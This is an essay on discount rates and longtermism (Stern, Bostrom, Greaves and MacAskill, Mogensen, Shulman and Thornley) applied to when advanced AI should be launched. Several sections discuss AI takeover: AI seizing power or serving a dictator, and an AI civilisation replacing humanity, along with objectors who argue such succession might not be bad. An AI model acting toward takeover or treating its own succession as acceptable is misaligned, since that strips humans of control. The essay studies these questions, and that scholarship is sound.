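These replies are strongest against constant discount rates, because they rely on the poor match between a steady percentage and the facts. They show that risk, investment returns and wealth are no evidence that time matters in itself, but they don't rule out that it does. Parfit also allowed that a discount rate might serve as a crude rule of thumb. The errors may be small enough to ignore for an official comparing roads that will last thirty years, but they become much larger over centuries. Not all philosophers accept Parfit's separation of time from these other factors, and Mintz-Woo defends a positive discount rate on welfare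 for decisions made under risk.

### Why Stern used 0.1% and not zero

In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern agreed with Ramsey that later welfare is worth as much as present welfare, yet he discounted it at 0.1% a year. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that this figure came entirely from an assumed yearly risk of human extinction. Stern called it a rate of pure time preference, which has caused some confusion. In the notation used here, he set ρ at zero and the background hazard h at 0.1%.

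If we learned that humanity would certainly still exist in 500 years, Stern would have no reason to discount the welfare of people living then. Someone with a true pure time preference of 0.1% would still give it only 61% of the weight of present welfare. Without new evidence about survival, the two would make the same decisions.

To use a rate of exactly zero, Stern would have had to assume that humanity was certain to survive, which would also have made total welfare over an endless future infinite.

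Stern's figure is an assumption, however, and a constant risk compounds over time. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving another century, but less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving another 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed. If the risk later fell sharply, the distant future would be worth far more than Stern's figure implies. Broome would leave the risk out of the discount rate and account for it separately, like any other uncertainty.

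Stern gave all generations equal weight but still discounted money. He assumed that consumption per person would grow by about 1.3% a year and set η, the curvature of utility, at 1, so Ramsey's formula gave R = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. Nearly all of this rate comes from the expectation that people will be richer. At 1.4%, climate damage of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £249,000 today, compared with about £7,600 at 5%. Critics objected that the review's case for acting quickly depended on the low rate. It did depend heavily on it, so the choice of rate matters a great deal, but Stern's rate might still be right.

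## The longtermist argument for delay

Stern's low discount rate supported acting quickly against climate change. With AI, giving all generations equal weight usually supports going slowly, because a mistake could destroy the whole future, while a late start would lose only a small part of it. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gave the best-known version of this argument. It addressed any technology that would let people settle other stars. AI is relevant because it could bring that technology sooner or end humanity first.

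### Bostrom's argument step by step

1. People who settled space could support an enormous number of worthwhile lives.
2. A future is better the more such lives it contains, and a life counts the same whenever it is lived.
3. Every year of delay in settling space therefore forgoes a great deal of value.
4. The opportunity will last for billions of years, but people today could realistically bring settlement forward or put it back by only years or decades.
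5. An existential catastrophe would destroy all or most of the opportunity.
6. So even a small cut in the risk of catastrophe does more good than any realistic gain in speed.

To support the first step, Bostrom multiplied some rough estimates. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. Each computer could then run 10^25 simulated human minds, and computers across the supercluster could run 10^38. If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay loses about 10^38 lives. Bostrom also assumed ten billion biological humans around each star instead, and still found that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives.

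The fourth and fifth steps favor delay, even though these numbers imply that speeding up settlement by a single second would do more good than almost any charity. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, so cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of that length.

The number of lives cancels out of this comparison, because doubling the future population doubles both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction. Someone who thinks simulated minds are worthless should accept the same ten-million-year delay as someone who counts all 10^38 of them. For a given reduction in extinction risk, the acceptable delay depends only on how long the future lasts. If it lasted a million years instead of a billion, a reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of 10,000 years. Both figures assume that the future ends on a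 fixed date, such as when the stars burn out.

### How much discounting the argument can bear

Bostrom remarked that the third step, his conclusion that delay wastes an enormous amount of value, would survive "some degree of time-discounting", and he is right about that step. Suppose people built one of his star-powered computers a thousand years from now. At ρ = 1%, its 10^25 minds would still count for more than 50 billion times as much as everyone alive today. Most of the supercluster would add almost nothing to the total, since light takes about 100 million years to cross it, but a few nearby stars would be enough to make the loss from delay enormous.

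The sixth step is much more fragile. Under the break-even rule for short delays, a delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the launch risk by more than (ρ + h) times its length. The table applies this rule to a five-year delay.

| Cut in launch risk from a five-year delay | Highest ρ + h at which the delay pays |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 2% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.2% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.02% |
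| 0.001 percentage points | 0.0002% |

If a delay would make AI much safer, someone who discounts at 1% can support it for the same reason as a longtermist. Bostrom made the stronger claim that even the slightest effect on the chance of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its timing, which requires a discount rate very close to zero. Even Stern's 0.1% would rule out a five-year delay that raised the chance of settlement by only a tenth of a percentage point.

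Discounting damages the argument if the weight given to future generations keeps falling. If the weight fell to one half over 70 years and then stayed there, the argument would be almost unaffected, because nearly all of the future would count equally. Bostrom also noted that utilitarians might have to compromise on equal weight if our actions could affect infinitely many people, but he set that possibility aside.

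### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a more general view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as starting about a century from now.

Greaves and MacAskill reply to the objection that the effects of our actions fade over time. They argue that some effects last because the world can enter a "persistent state", one it is likely to stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example. Rule by an AI system that can copy itself and never ages might be another, whether the system seized power for itself or served a dictator who wanted an ideology to outlive him. If people can change the odds of entering such a state,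 they can influence the far future without predicting anything else about it.

Their benchmark for doing good in the near future is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. With 10^24 future beings, their main estimate, each $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. With only 10^14, an estimate that leaves out space settlement and digital minds, each $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives.

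They concede that no hard evidence supports the figures for AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the leading arguments for an AI catastrophe are weak, the case for longtermism may weaken too, making poverty and global health relatively more attractive causes. However, on the estimate of 10^14 future beings, the reduction in risk per dollar could be 4,000 times smaller than estimated before bednets did as much good per dollar.

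Discounting quickly erases that margin. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time preference (ρ) "near-essential", and say that the argument fails at even a modest positive rate. Their smallest estimate assumes ten billion people in each century for a million years. At ρ = 1%, everyone living more than a century from now counts for as much as 3.7 billion present lives, and $100 spent on AI safety does about a seventh as much good as $100 spent on bednets. At ρ = 0.1%, it does three to four times as much good as the bednets.

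A modest discount rate weakens the longtermist argument less if vast populations arrive early. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the Solar System could support 10^23 digital lives per century. Suppose this has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, starting 1,000 years from now. At ρ = 1%, $100 of safety spending would then be worth about 4.5 lives, far more than the same money would save through bednets. If it started 2,000 years from now, the $100 would be worth about 0.0002 lives. People who discount at 1% can therefore be longtermists in practice if they expect digital minds fairly soon.

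Such people would spend heavily on safety but would not accept long delays, because postponing the launch would also postpone the digital minds. The number of minds at stake affects how much money people should spend on making AI safe, but not how long a delay they should accept. At ρ = 1%, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about a year of delay.

Discounting affects how the interests of future people compare with those of people alive now. About 63 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would result in 63 million deaths. With 10^14 people still to come and no discounting, a delay that cut the risk of extinction by just one in a million would save more lives than that in expectation.

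This comparison goes beyond what Greaves and MacAskill set out to prove. Their argument relies on far-future benefits that people can obtain without net harm in the near future. Funding safety research meets that condition, but a delay that postpones cures might not, unless it also protects enough of the people now alive. Strong longtermism therefore supports safety research more directly than it supports a pause.

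### Why a patient planner still launches

Bostrom reduced the utilitarian's task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Taken strictly, the maxim does not require delaying AI for as long as safety research keeps making progress, because AI is not the only thing that could end humanity. A well-aligned system might protect people from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and hostile AI.

Suppose a planner has no time preference and wants only for humanity to reach a lasting, flourishing future. Launching AI today has an 80% chance of success, and success would end all other dangers. Until then, civilisation faces a background hazard of 0.1% a year. Even if safety research eventually makes the launch perfectly safe, the probability of success after a wait of t years is e^(−0.001t), the chance that humanity survives the wait. This falls below 80% after 223 years, so any longer wait is worse than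 launching today.

In general, the longest wait that could ever be worthwhile is

ln(1 / (1 − p)) / h

where p is the launch risk today. At h = 0.1%, it is about 690 years if the launch risk is 50% and about 4,600 years if it is 99%. Even a launch that would almost certainly end in disaster is eventually the better gamble, because a constant hazard makes extinction certain in the end. This reasoning would fail if people could drive the background hazard towards zero without advanced AI. They could then afford to wait much longer, perhaps indefinitely.

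The best wait is usually far shorter than this ceiling. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the risk cutoff at h = 0.1% is about 0.9%, and a planner who starts from a 20% risk should wait 29 years. Suppose a government cares only about its own country's survival and believes the country has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war. Its cutoff is 8.7%, which it would reach after about eight years. This government is no more impatient than the planner, yet it would launch 21 years earlier and expose everyone to about nine times the risk.

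### Whether an AI civilisation could carry on

Some utilitarians who oppose a pause reject the fifth step of the argument when the catastrophe is a takeover by AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the stars, but AI systems that displaced humanity might settle them and might have lives worth living. Someone who ignores dates of birth on grounds of impartiality should presumably ignore species too. On this view, the usual case for delay rests on attachment to the human species rather than concern for welfare, and a takeover would be a violent version of what already happens when each generation dies and leaves the world to its successors.

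Bostrom cannot easily dismiss this, since his 10^38 lives are simulated minds. Greaves and MacAskill also count non-biological descendants, and they think an AI that took over might create an enormous population of other AIs whose welfare would matter. But they conclude that if the population will be large either way, what matters is how well its members live, which people can still influence by shaping the AI's goals. This part of their case does not depend on whether it is good to create additional happy people.

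One reply to the objection is that the successors might not be conscious. A machine could plan, trade and build without feeling anything, and a galaxy full of such machines would contain no welfare. The objectors answer that many leading theories of consciousness allow for digital minds, but that shows only that conscious AI is possible. The systems that win a struggle for control might not be conscious, and even if they are, they might not fill the galaxy with others like themselves.

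Another reply is that our grandchildren will probably care about much of what we care about, because human generations share genes, upbringing and culture. AI systems might share some of these concerns, since they learn from human writing. But an AI that had killed or subdued humanity would have shown little regard for the welfare of others, which is a reason to expect it to care less about welfare than an average AI would. The objectors are right that values different from ours are not necessarily worse by an impartial standard. Still, most possible goals have nothing to do with anyone's welfare, and a civilisation that pursued one of them would produce welfare only by accident.

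The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The objectors say that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, so people should suspend judgement about the distant future and decide based on nearer effects, such as earlier cures. Their opponents reply that an AI takeover, unlike a delay, is irreversible, so ignorance is a reason to find out first. This argument works only if people use the delay to learn and would be willing to hand over to AI successors who turned out to deserve it. A delay that merely entrenched human control would prevent that handover.

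To represent the dispute in the model, let q be the share of the future's value that survives a takeover. The expected value of a launch becomes 1 − (1 − q)p instead of 1 − p, so the takeover risk counts at (1 − q) times its size. The best wait shortens by ln(1 / (1 − q)) / s years, or disappears if it was already shorter than that. The table uses a launch risk of 20%, all of it from takeover, and a background hazard of 0.1% that destroys all of the future's value. As before, fast safety progress removes 20% of the remaining risk each year and slow progress removes 5%.

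| Value surviving a takeover (q) | ρ = 0, fast progress | ρ = 0, slow progress | ρ = 1%, fast progress | ρ = 1%, slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 46 years | 6.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 14 years | 32 years | 3.4 years | none |
| 90% | 6.7 years | 0.9 years | none | none |

Suspending judgement about the value of an AI civilisation does not remove the case for delay. Someone who thinks such a civilisation is equally likely to be worthless or just as good as a human one should set q at 50%, which shortens the best wait at ρ = 0 by only three years if progress is fast. To remove the case for waiting at ρ = 0, q must be at least 98% under fast progress or 90% under slow progress. The objectors could reach these values by giving substantial weight to AI civilisations much better than ours, but they would also have to count futures worse than nothing, such as ones full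 of suffering. If a takeover would be as bad as a successful launch is good, q is −1, and the best wait at ρ = 0 rises to 20 years under fast progress or 59 years under slow progress.

If the objectors are right about q, the main victims of a takeover are the people alive when it happens. The argument then shifts from the far future to the present generation, which also has much to lose from delay. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. This would save about 80 million of today's people in expectation, while about 680 million would die during the pause. If AI could have saved them all, the pause would be much worse for people now alive than no pause. That assumption is generous about how soon AI could prevent every death, and even under it, a pause that cut the risk by ten percentage points would save more people in expectation than would die during it.

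### The ten-million-year pause

Many people find it absurd to wait ten million years for one percentage point less risk. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom felt "extremely uneasy" that politicians might treat one of Bostrom's earlier arguments as "a guide to policy worth taking literally". He feels this even more strongly about Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing. In that paper, Bostrom asked what would be best for people who already exist and left the impersonal question for later work.

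In 2003, Bostrom used the figure of ten million years to show how much more safety matters than speed, not to propose a pause of that length. Such a pause would make sense only if the background hazard were below about one in a billion a year. In Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, mammal species last half a million to six million years on average, which implies a much higher hazard. Someone who gives every generation equal weight can reject the pause for that reason alone.

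The pause might still seem absurd even if humanity really would be safe for ten million years. Some critics blame reasoning that lets a tiny chance of an immense benefit outweigh everything else. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it almost certainly saves nobody. They call this worry fanaticism and consider it one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

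The charge of fanaticism doesn't fit the long pause well, though, because one percentage point is not a tiny probability. People wear seat belts and helmets to reduce risks of about one in a million. The objection is stronger when the effect on risk is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill consider $1 billion of safety spending that cuts the risk by one in 100,000, and they think a society should take that reduction seriously. A donor who gave $10,000 of the money would have a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, and they are less sure about that case.

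Refusing to act on tiny probabilities also has drawbacks. Suppose each gamble in a series has a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a vastly larger prize. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the first gamble to the last must at some point turn down a vastly larger prize because its probability is slightly lower. Greaves and MacAskill cite this result, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, as a reason to suspect that our intuitions about small probabilities are mistaken.

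A positive discount rate would rule out the long pause, but only by making the distant future count for almost nothing, which seems too drastic a response to one case. The pause would deprive more than 300,000 generations of cures and comforts they could have had. Someone can believe that people born after the pause matter just as much and still doubt that all these generations have a duty to make that sacrifice.

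Greaves and MacAskill try to close this gap between what is best and what people ought to do. They argue that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral prohibition applies. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that high stakes make our other moral reasons insignificant. He adds that our choices change which people will exist, so a worse future may not be worse for anyone. If so, the fact that an outcome is better could fail to give us a duty to bring it about.

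Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right, letting people die of diseases that AI could cure is not a small sacrifice for those people. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal form of longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive form, and leave open which is more plausible. Spending more on AI safety, or accepting a short delay that makes AI much safer, requires only modest sacrifices for the far future. Justifying a pause of thousands of generations would require a far more expansive view, which does not follow from a zero discount rate alone.

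## The case for discounting future generations

An old objection to giving every generation equal weight is that it requires too much sacrifice from the earliest generations. An AI pause lasting thousands of generations would be an extreme example. Economists raised this objection about saving long before anyone applied it to AI. Savings usually grow, so a society that doesn't care when people benefit always has some reason to consume less now and more later.

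### How much a zero rate would make us save

The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that only the present generation can make, where each unit of consumption it gives up yields a small benefit every year forever. Suppose we can give up £1,000 to provide one penny a year forever, and later generations will be no richer than we are. At ρ = 1%, the pennies are worth £1 today, so we should keep our money. At ρ = 0, they are worth more than any finite sum, so we should give up the £1,000. In a passage that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

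A simple growth model puts a figure on the strain. Suppose all output comes from capital, which earns a constant return, so that consumption grows at the savings rate times that return. People save the best amount when the return on capital equals the consumption discount rate, R. Combining this with Ramsey's formula gives

savings rate = (1 − ρ/R) / η

The table shows the share of output that people should save if capital earns 5% a year.

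| Curvature of utility (η) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% | 13% |

Mogensen reports that Arrow put the best savings rate without time preference at two-thirds or more. The formula gives two-thirds when η = 1.5. Stern's values for climate change, a 0.1% rate of time preference and η = 1, would have people save 98% of output. With no time preference and η = 1, people should save everything and never consume. No plan is then best, because putting off consumption a little longer always looks better. In the 1960s, the economist Tjalling Koopmans found that planners in growth models can run into this problem if they give later generations too much weight.

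A higher η reduces the saving required, because people who save make their descendants richer, and an extra pound then does less for them. At η = 3, a society with no time preference should save a third of its output, less than an impatient one with ρ = 3% and η = 1. The economist William Nordhaus, Stern's best-known critic, treated η as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations and favoured a fairly high value. Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor replied that at η = 3, moving money from a rich person to someone with a fifth of their resources would do good even if more than 99% of it were lost, because an extra pound means 5^3, or 125, times as much to the poorer person. Few people who want a high η for climate policy also want taxes on that scale.

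The model is the weaker part of the objection. In real economies, much of output comes from labour, and new inventions make people richer whether or not they save more. Suppose capital earns a third of all income, 5% of it wears out each year, and invention raises incomes by 2% a year. With η = 1.5, the best share of output to invest in the long run is 29% at ρ = 0 and 26% at ρ = 1%. Both figures are close to what the world already invests. However, advanced AI could make the model's alarming result more realistic, because if machines replaced human workers, nearly all output would come from capital.

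A high η avoids Arrow's conclusion about saving because later people will be richer. The same argument cannot be used against a pause on AI, because a catastrophe could mean that there are no later people. A high η also makes the extra income from AI less valuable, which weakens the reason to launch soon. Someone who uses a high η to avoid Arrow's conclusion should therefore be willing to wait longer for AI.

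Parfit answered that if there is a limit to the sacrifice we can ask of people, we should state it directly. Beard and Kaczmarek, who propose such a limit, think it unfair to ask present people to bear a cost merely because they are well placed to help. They would ask it only when the future benefit exceeds what the cost would grow to if invested at the long-term interest rate. Over thirty years, this is a reasonable test of whether a sacrifice is worth making. But over five centuries, an interest rate of 5% would require a benefit 39 billion times the cost, so their limit leads to the same result that made constant discounting look absurd.

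### Ranking endless futures

Another argument for discounting is mathematical. Without discounting, an endless future of good lives and an endless future of slightly better lives both have infinite total welfare, so we cannot use their totals to decide which is better. We might hope to rank such futures without adding up welfare, using two principles that seem obvious. The first, which economists call the Pareto principle, is that a change is an improvement if it makes some generation better off and none worse off. The second is that the future as a whole is neither better nor worse if two generations swap their levels of welfare.

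These principles conflict if we allow infinitely many swaps between generations. Suppose every odd-numbered generation has good lives and every even-numbered one has bad lives. A future that differs only in that the second generation also has good lives is better under the Pareto principle. But both futures contain infinitely many generations with good lives and infinitely many with bad ones, so we could turn one future into the other by reordering the generations, and equal treatment implies that the two are equally good. Economists therefore usually require only that a finite number of swaps make no difference to how good a future is.

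Even this modest requirement leads to impossibility results. In 1965 Peter Diamond published a proof that no complete ranking can meet both principles and also be continuous, which means roughly that tiny changes in everyone's welfare never cause a sudden jump in the ranking. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and proved that no formula can meet both principles while giving every endless future a score, with higher scores for better futures. Their result holds even if a generation's lives can only be good or bad.

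The proof starts from a family of futures, one for each point on a line, arranged so that any move to the right turns infinitely many bad generations into good ones. Improving a single generation in one of these futures must raise its score, but the new score must stay below that of every future further to the right, which has infinitely many more good generations. Each future therefore needs a gap between its original and improved scores, and none of these gaps may overlap. A line has uncountably many points, but only countably many non-overlapping gaps fit among the real numbers, so the scores cannot exist.

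Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings meeting both principles exist, but mathematicians have since shown that nobody can write one down explicitly. Discounting at a constant rate provides a usable formula, but it gives up equal treatment. Koopmans showed in 1960 that, under some natural conditions, a continuous score whose standards stay the same over time must involve some impatience.

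Defenders of equal weight can give up completeness instead. Under an overtaking rule, one future is better than another if its running total of welfare eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This rule respects both principles and settles most comparisons that matter, but it leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose the generations in one future have welfare of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and those in another have 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The lead changes with every generation, so neither total stays ahead and the rule can't rank the two futures.

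An overtaking rule can compare any two launch dates for AI. But if safety research keeps lowering the risk and nothing else threatens humanity, every later date is better than every earlier one, so no date is best, which is Koopmans's difficulty again. A constant background hazard removes this difficulty because it makes the expected future finite, so someone who counts every expected life equally can simply add them up. The impossibility results are therefore a serious problem for a theory of infinite futures, but a poor reason to choose ρ = 1% for a decision about AI.

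### Owing more to closer generations

Stern rejected pure time preference, but he described one argument for it as the only ethical one "that has some traction". That argument rests on people's ties to their children and later descendants, so Mogensen, who took his paper's title from Stern's words, calls the view discounting for kinship.

Mogensen argues that a generation can collectively have special reasons to care about certain people even where its individual members do not. In his example, two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, can save two of three drowning people, but only by acting together. One of the three is Hiroko's child and another is Nadezhda's. Neither mother has a special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both children. In the same way, everyone now alive might together have more reason to care about the next generation than about later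 ones. He suggests that this collective standpoint suits problems that need international action, including risks from AI.

Mogensen also answers two objections from Parfit. Parfit thought that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that most people would find it worse to turn a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger. Parfit also argued that favouritism towards relatives must level off, so it cannot support a constant discount rate. Mogensen agrees, but denies that this is a defect. A rate that falls over time may lead later generations to undo our plans, but they are different people with different loyalties, so he sees no inconsistency if they disagree with us.

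The argument justifies much less discounting than economists usually apply. We owe something even to strangers, and a distant descendant should not count for less than a stranger alive today. At ρ = 1.5%, a person living in 500 years counts for 1/1,710 as much as one of us. Mogensen points out that to accept that weight, we would have to value a benefit to a relative more than the same benefit to each of 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. Leaving aside the risk of extinction, he finds it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

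Even with weights that low, the distant future matters a great deal. If humanity lasts a million years at its present size, a floor of 1/500 on the weights makes its future worth at least 2,000 years of present welfare, twice as much as a constant discount rate of 0.1% would. With no background hazard, cutting the launch risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about 20 years. Mogensen accepts that discounting for kinship does not resolve Arrow's worry about sacrifice.

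Kinship depends on how people are related, not on when they live, so it gives no reason to prefer the earlier birth in Broome's example of the frozen embryo. If AI greatly lengthened lives, fewer generations would separate us from the people living in 500 years, and we might be among them. Discounting by kinship would then give more weight to what happens in 500 years. Digital minds are a harder case because people may disagree about whether they would be our kin, though even as strangers they would have some claim on us.

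Mogensen thinks people may favour themselves over their descendants, but that kinship does not require them to, whereas they probably must favour closer descendants over more distant ones to some extent. A generation could therefore accept a long pause in AI development for the sake of its great-grandchildren without doing anything wrong. It is less clear that people who would live through the pause unharmed may vote for it at the expense of those who are already ill.

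Beard and Kaczmarek make a broader argument based on who can help whom. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Only people in A can help the miners trapped there, while people from both shafts can help those trapped in B. If everyone cared equally about all the trapped miners, those in B would receive more help, so people in A should favour their own shaft. Time is also one-way, since future people can help one another but cannot help us.

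The example works for poverty or disease in 2200, which people alive then can also fight, but not for extinction. If an AI system kills everyone in the 2030s, nobody will be alive in 2200 to help, so later people depend entirely on those alive now. By Beard and Kaczmarek's own reasoning, the present generation should not give the future less weight in this case on the grounds that others will share the work.

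### Nordhaus against Stern

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about how quickly to cut carbon emissions mainly because they used different discount rates. According to Mogensen, Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5%, whereas Stern set it at 0.1%, solely to allow for the chance of extinction. Nordhaus therefore discounted money at 4.5% a year, and Stern at 1.4%. At Nordhaus's rate, £1 million of climate damage a century from now is equivalent to about £12,000 today, roughly a twentieth of the figure at Stern's rate.

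Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn on their savings. £1 invested at 4.5% for a century becomes about £82. If spending that pound on a climate project would avoid only £10 of damage, future people would be better off if it were invested at 4.5% instead. A government that ignored market returns out of concern for its descendants could leave them poorer. This argument is about how best to help future people, so even someone who gives their welfare equal weight (ρ = 0) should take it seriously.

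The argument from market returns has two weaknesses as a guide to AI. First, somebody must actually make the investment and pass on the proceeds, and no sum of money would compensate people for a catastrophe that prevented them from existing. Second, a market return does not determine ρ. With 2% growth, a 5% return fits ρ = 1% with η = 2, ρ = 3% with η = 1, or ρ = 0 with η = 2.5. These combinations are interchangeable for small investments in a growing economy, but not in the model of the launch decision, where a higher ρ can shorten the best wait by decades.

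Nordhaus also objected on political grounds, accusing Stern of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and of relying on a British utilitarian tradition that others need not share. Mogensen replies that Nordhaus himself recommended a single carbon price for the whole world, and that philosophers who reject utilitarianism, such as Rawls and Simon Caney, also reject time preference. *The Environmental Impacts of the Coronavirus* makes a democratic version of the objection. Rich countries give less than 1% of national income in foreign aid, so their citizens plainly do not treat everyone alike, and a policy that assumed they did would replace their actual preferences with idealised ones. But small aid budgets show that people favour those close to them, not that they value people less for living later.

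Experts on discounting disagree about ρ, the rate of pure time preference. For *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) contacted 627 researchers who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and 185 supplied figures. The most common value was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. About 38% of respondents chose a value between zero and 0.1%. These answers do not support the broad consensus on a zero or near-zero rate that the United Nations climate panel had reported.

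The same experts agreed much more closely about the rate for money. Their median recommendation was 2%, more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% would have been comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Respondents who relied only on ethical considerations recommended a rate about two percentage points lower than those who relied only on market returns, but most relied on both. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues later found strong support for 2% among philosophers too, in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023).

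People who agree on a 2% discount rate can settle a climate policy and still disagree about AI, because they can reach 2% with no time preference or with a lot of it. The table applies the values of ρ from the survey and from Nordhaus to a launch with a 20% risk today and a background hazard of 0.1% a year. As before, safety research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow.

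| ρ | Risk cut needed to justify a five-year delay | Best wait, fast progress | Best wait, slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most common answer) | 0.4 points | 17 years | 46 years |
| 0.5% (median) | 2.4 points | 9 years | 13 years |
| 1.1% (mean) | 4.9 points | 6 years | 1 year |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 6.7 points | 5 years | none |

A government deferring to the experts would have to choose between the most common answer, the median and the mean, and under slow progress that choice alone would move the launch by decades. The survey asked about public investments with long-term effects, so some respondents might have answered differently if asked about human survival.

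### What voters will pay for

Even if ρ should be zero, a democratic government might have no right to apply that rate against its citizens' wishes. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think that a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations would lose most voters' support. It would favour very costly measures for tiny reductions in existential risk. Their examples include sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and large salaries for researchers to work on something other than dangerous technology. Governments would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for these measures. Strict control of new technology would also deny present people cures that they could have had.

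Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify doing much more to prevent catastrophes without counting future generations, using the cost-benefit analysis they already apply to road safety. They start from Ord's estimates of the risks over a century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

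Shulman and Thornley then estimate that a set of precautions, including better detection of new diseases, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that these precautions would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7%, the highest rate in the official guidance they cite, reduces this to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the benefits exceed the cost even if future generations count for nothing.

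The assumed cut in risk is a judgement, supported mainly by the view that it is a modest target. The paper's own best estimate is 0.5 points. The paper also spreads the century's danger evenly over the decades, which understates the benefit of acting now if advanced AI arrives soon. If the precautions achieved only half the assumed cut, they would no longer be worthwhile at the 7% rate, but they still would be at 3% with the department's main value of $11.8 million a life.

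Shulman and Thornley expect such a policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one would, because the most effective precautions are also cheap ways to save lives now, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. For projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild, they would let governments spend what citizens are willing to pay. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year. That willingness can change. In one survey they cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

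None of this supports a positive ρ on ethical grounds. Voters' impatience may limit what a government can do, but it doesn't make later lives less valuable, a distinction Parfit drew. Their impatience still affects what someone who gives all generations equal weight should campaign for. Safety research clearly passes the ordinary test, and a slowdown might. If slowing AI cut this decade's risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the same method would value the cut at about $6.5 trillion to Americans, even at the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate. The slowdown would pass if it cost them less than that in lost income and delayed cures.

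### Whether discounting weakens the case for a pause

Beard and Kaczmarek end their defence of time preference by accepting that discounting weakens our obligation to prevent extinction, but they call the reduction "relatively small and unimportant". If they are right, much of this dispute is unnecessary. They add that discounting weakens other long-term aims far more, including that of quickly building a technologically mature civilisation among the stars. If many of the dangers we face come from rushing towards that goal, people who discount the future may have even more reason to prevent extinction.

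They give no calculation to support the first part, and it is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Even with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, discounting at 1% removes about nine-tenths of the value of preventing extinction, and 99.99% if humanity could otherwise expect to last a million years. Preventing extinction may still be well worth doing at ρ = 1%, as Shulman and Thornley's figures suggest.

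The second part is right when maturity is far away. Suppose maturity would make life a thousand times better but is 2,000 years away. At ρ = 1%, bringing it forward by a year is worth about one minute of present welfare, while a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction today is worth about a year. Someone who discounts at that rate has almost no reason to bring maturity forward and a strong reason to keep civilisation going. Discounting increases the value of the risk cut relative to reaching maturity a year sooner from 10,000 times to more than 400,000 times.

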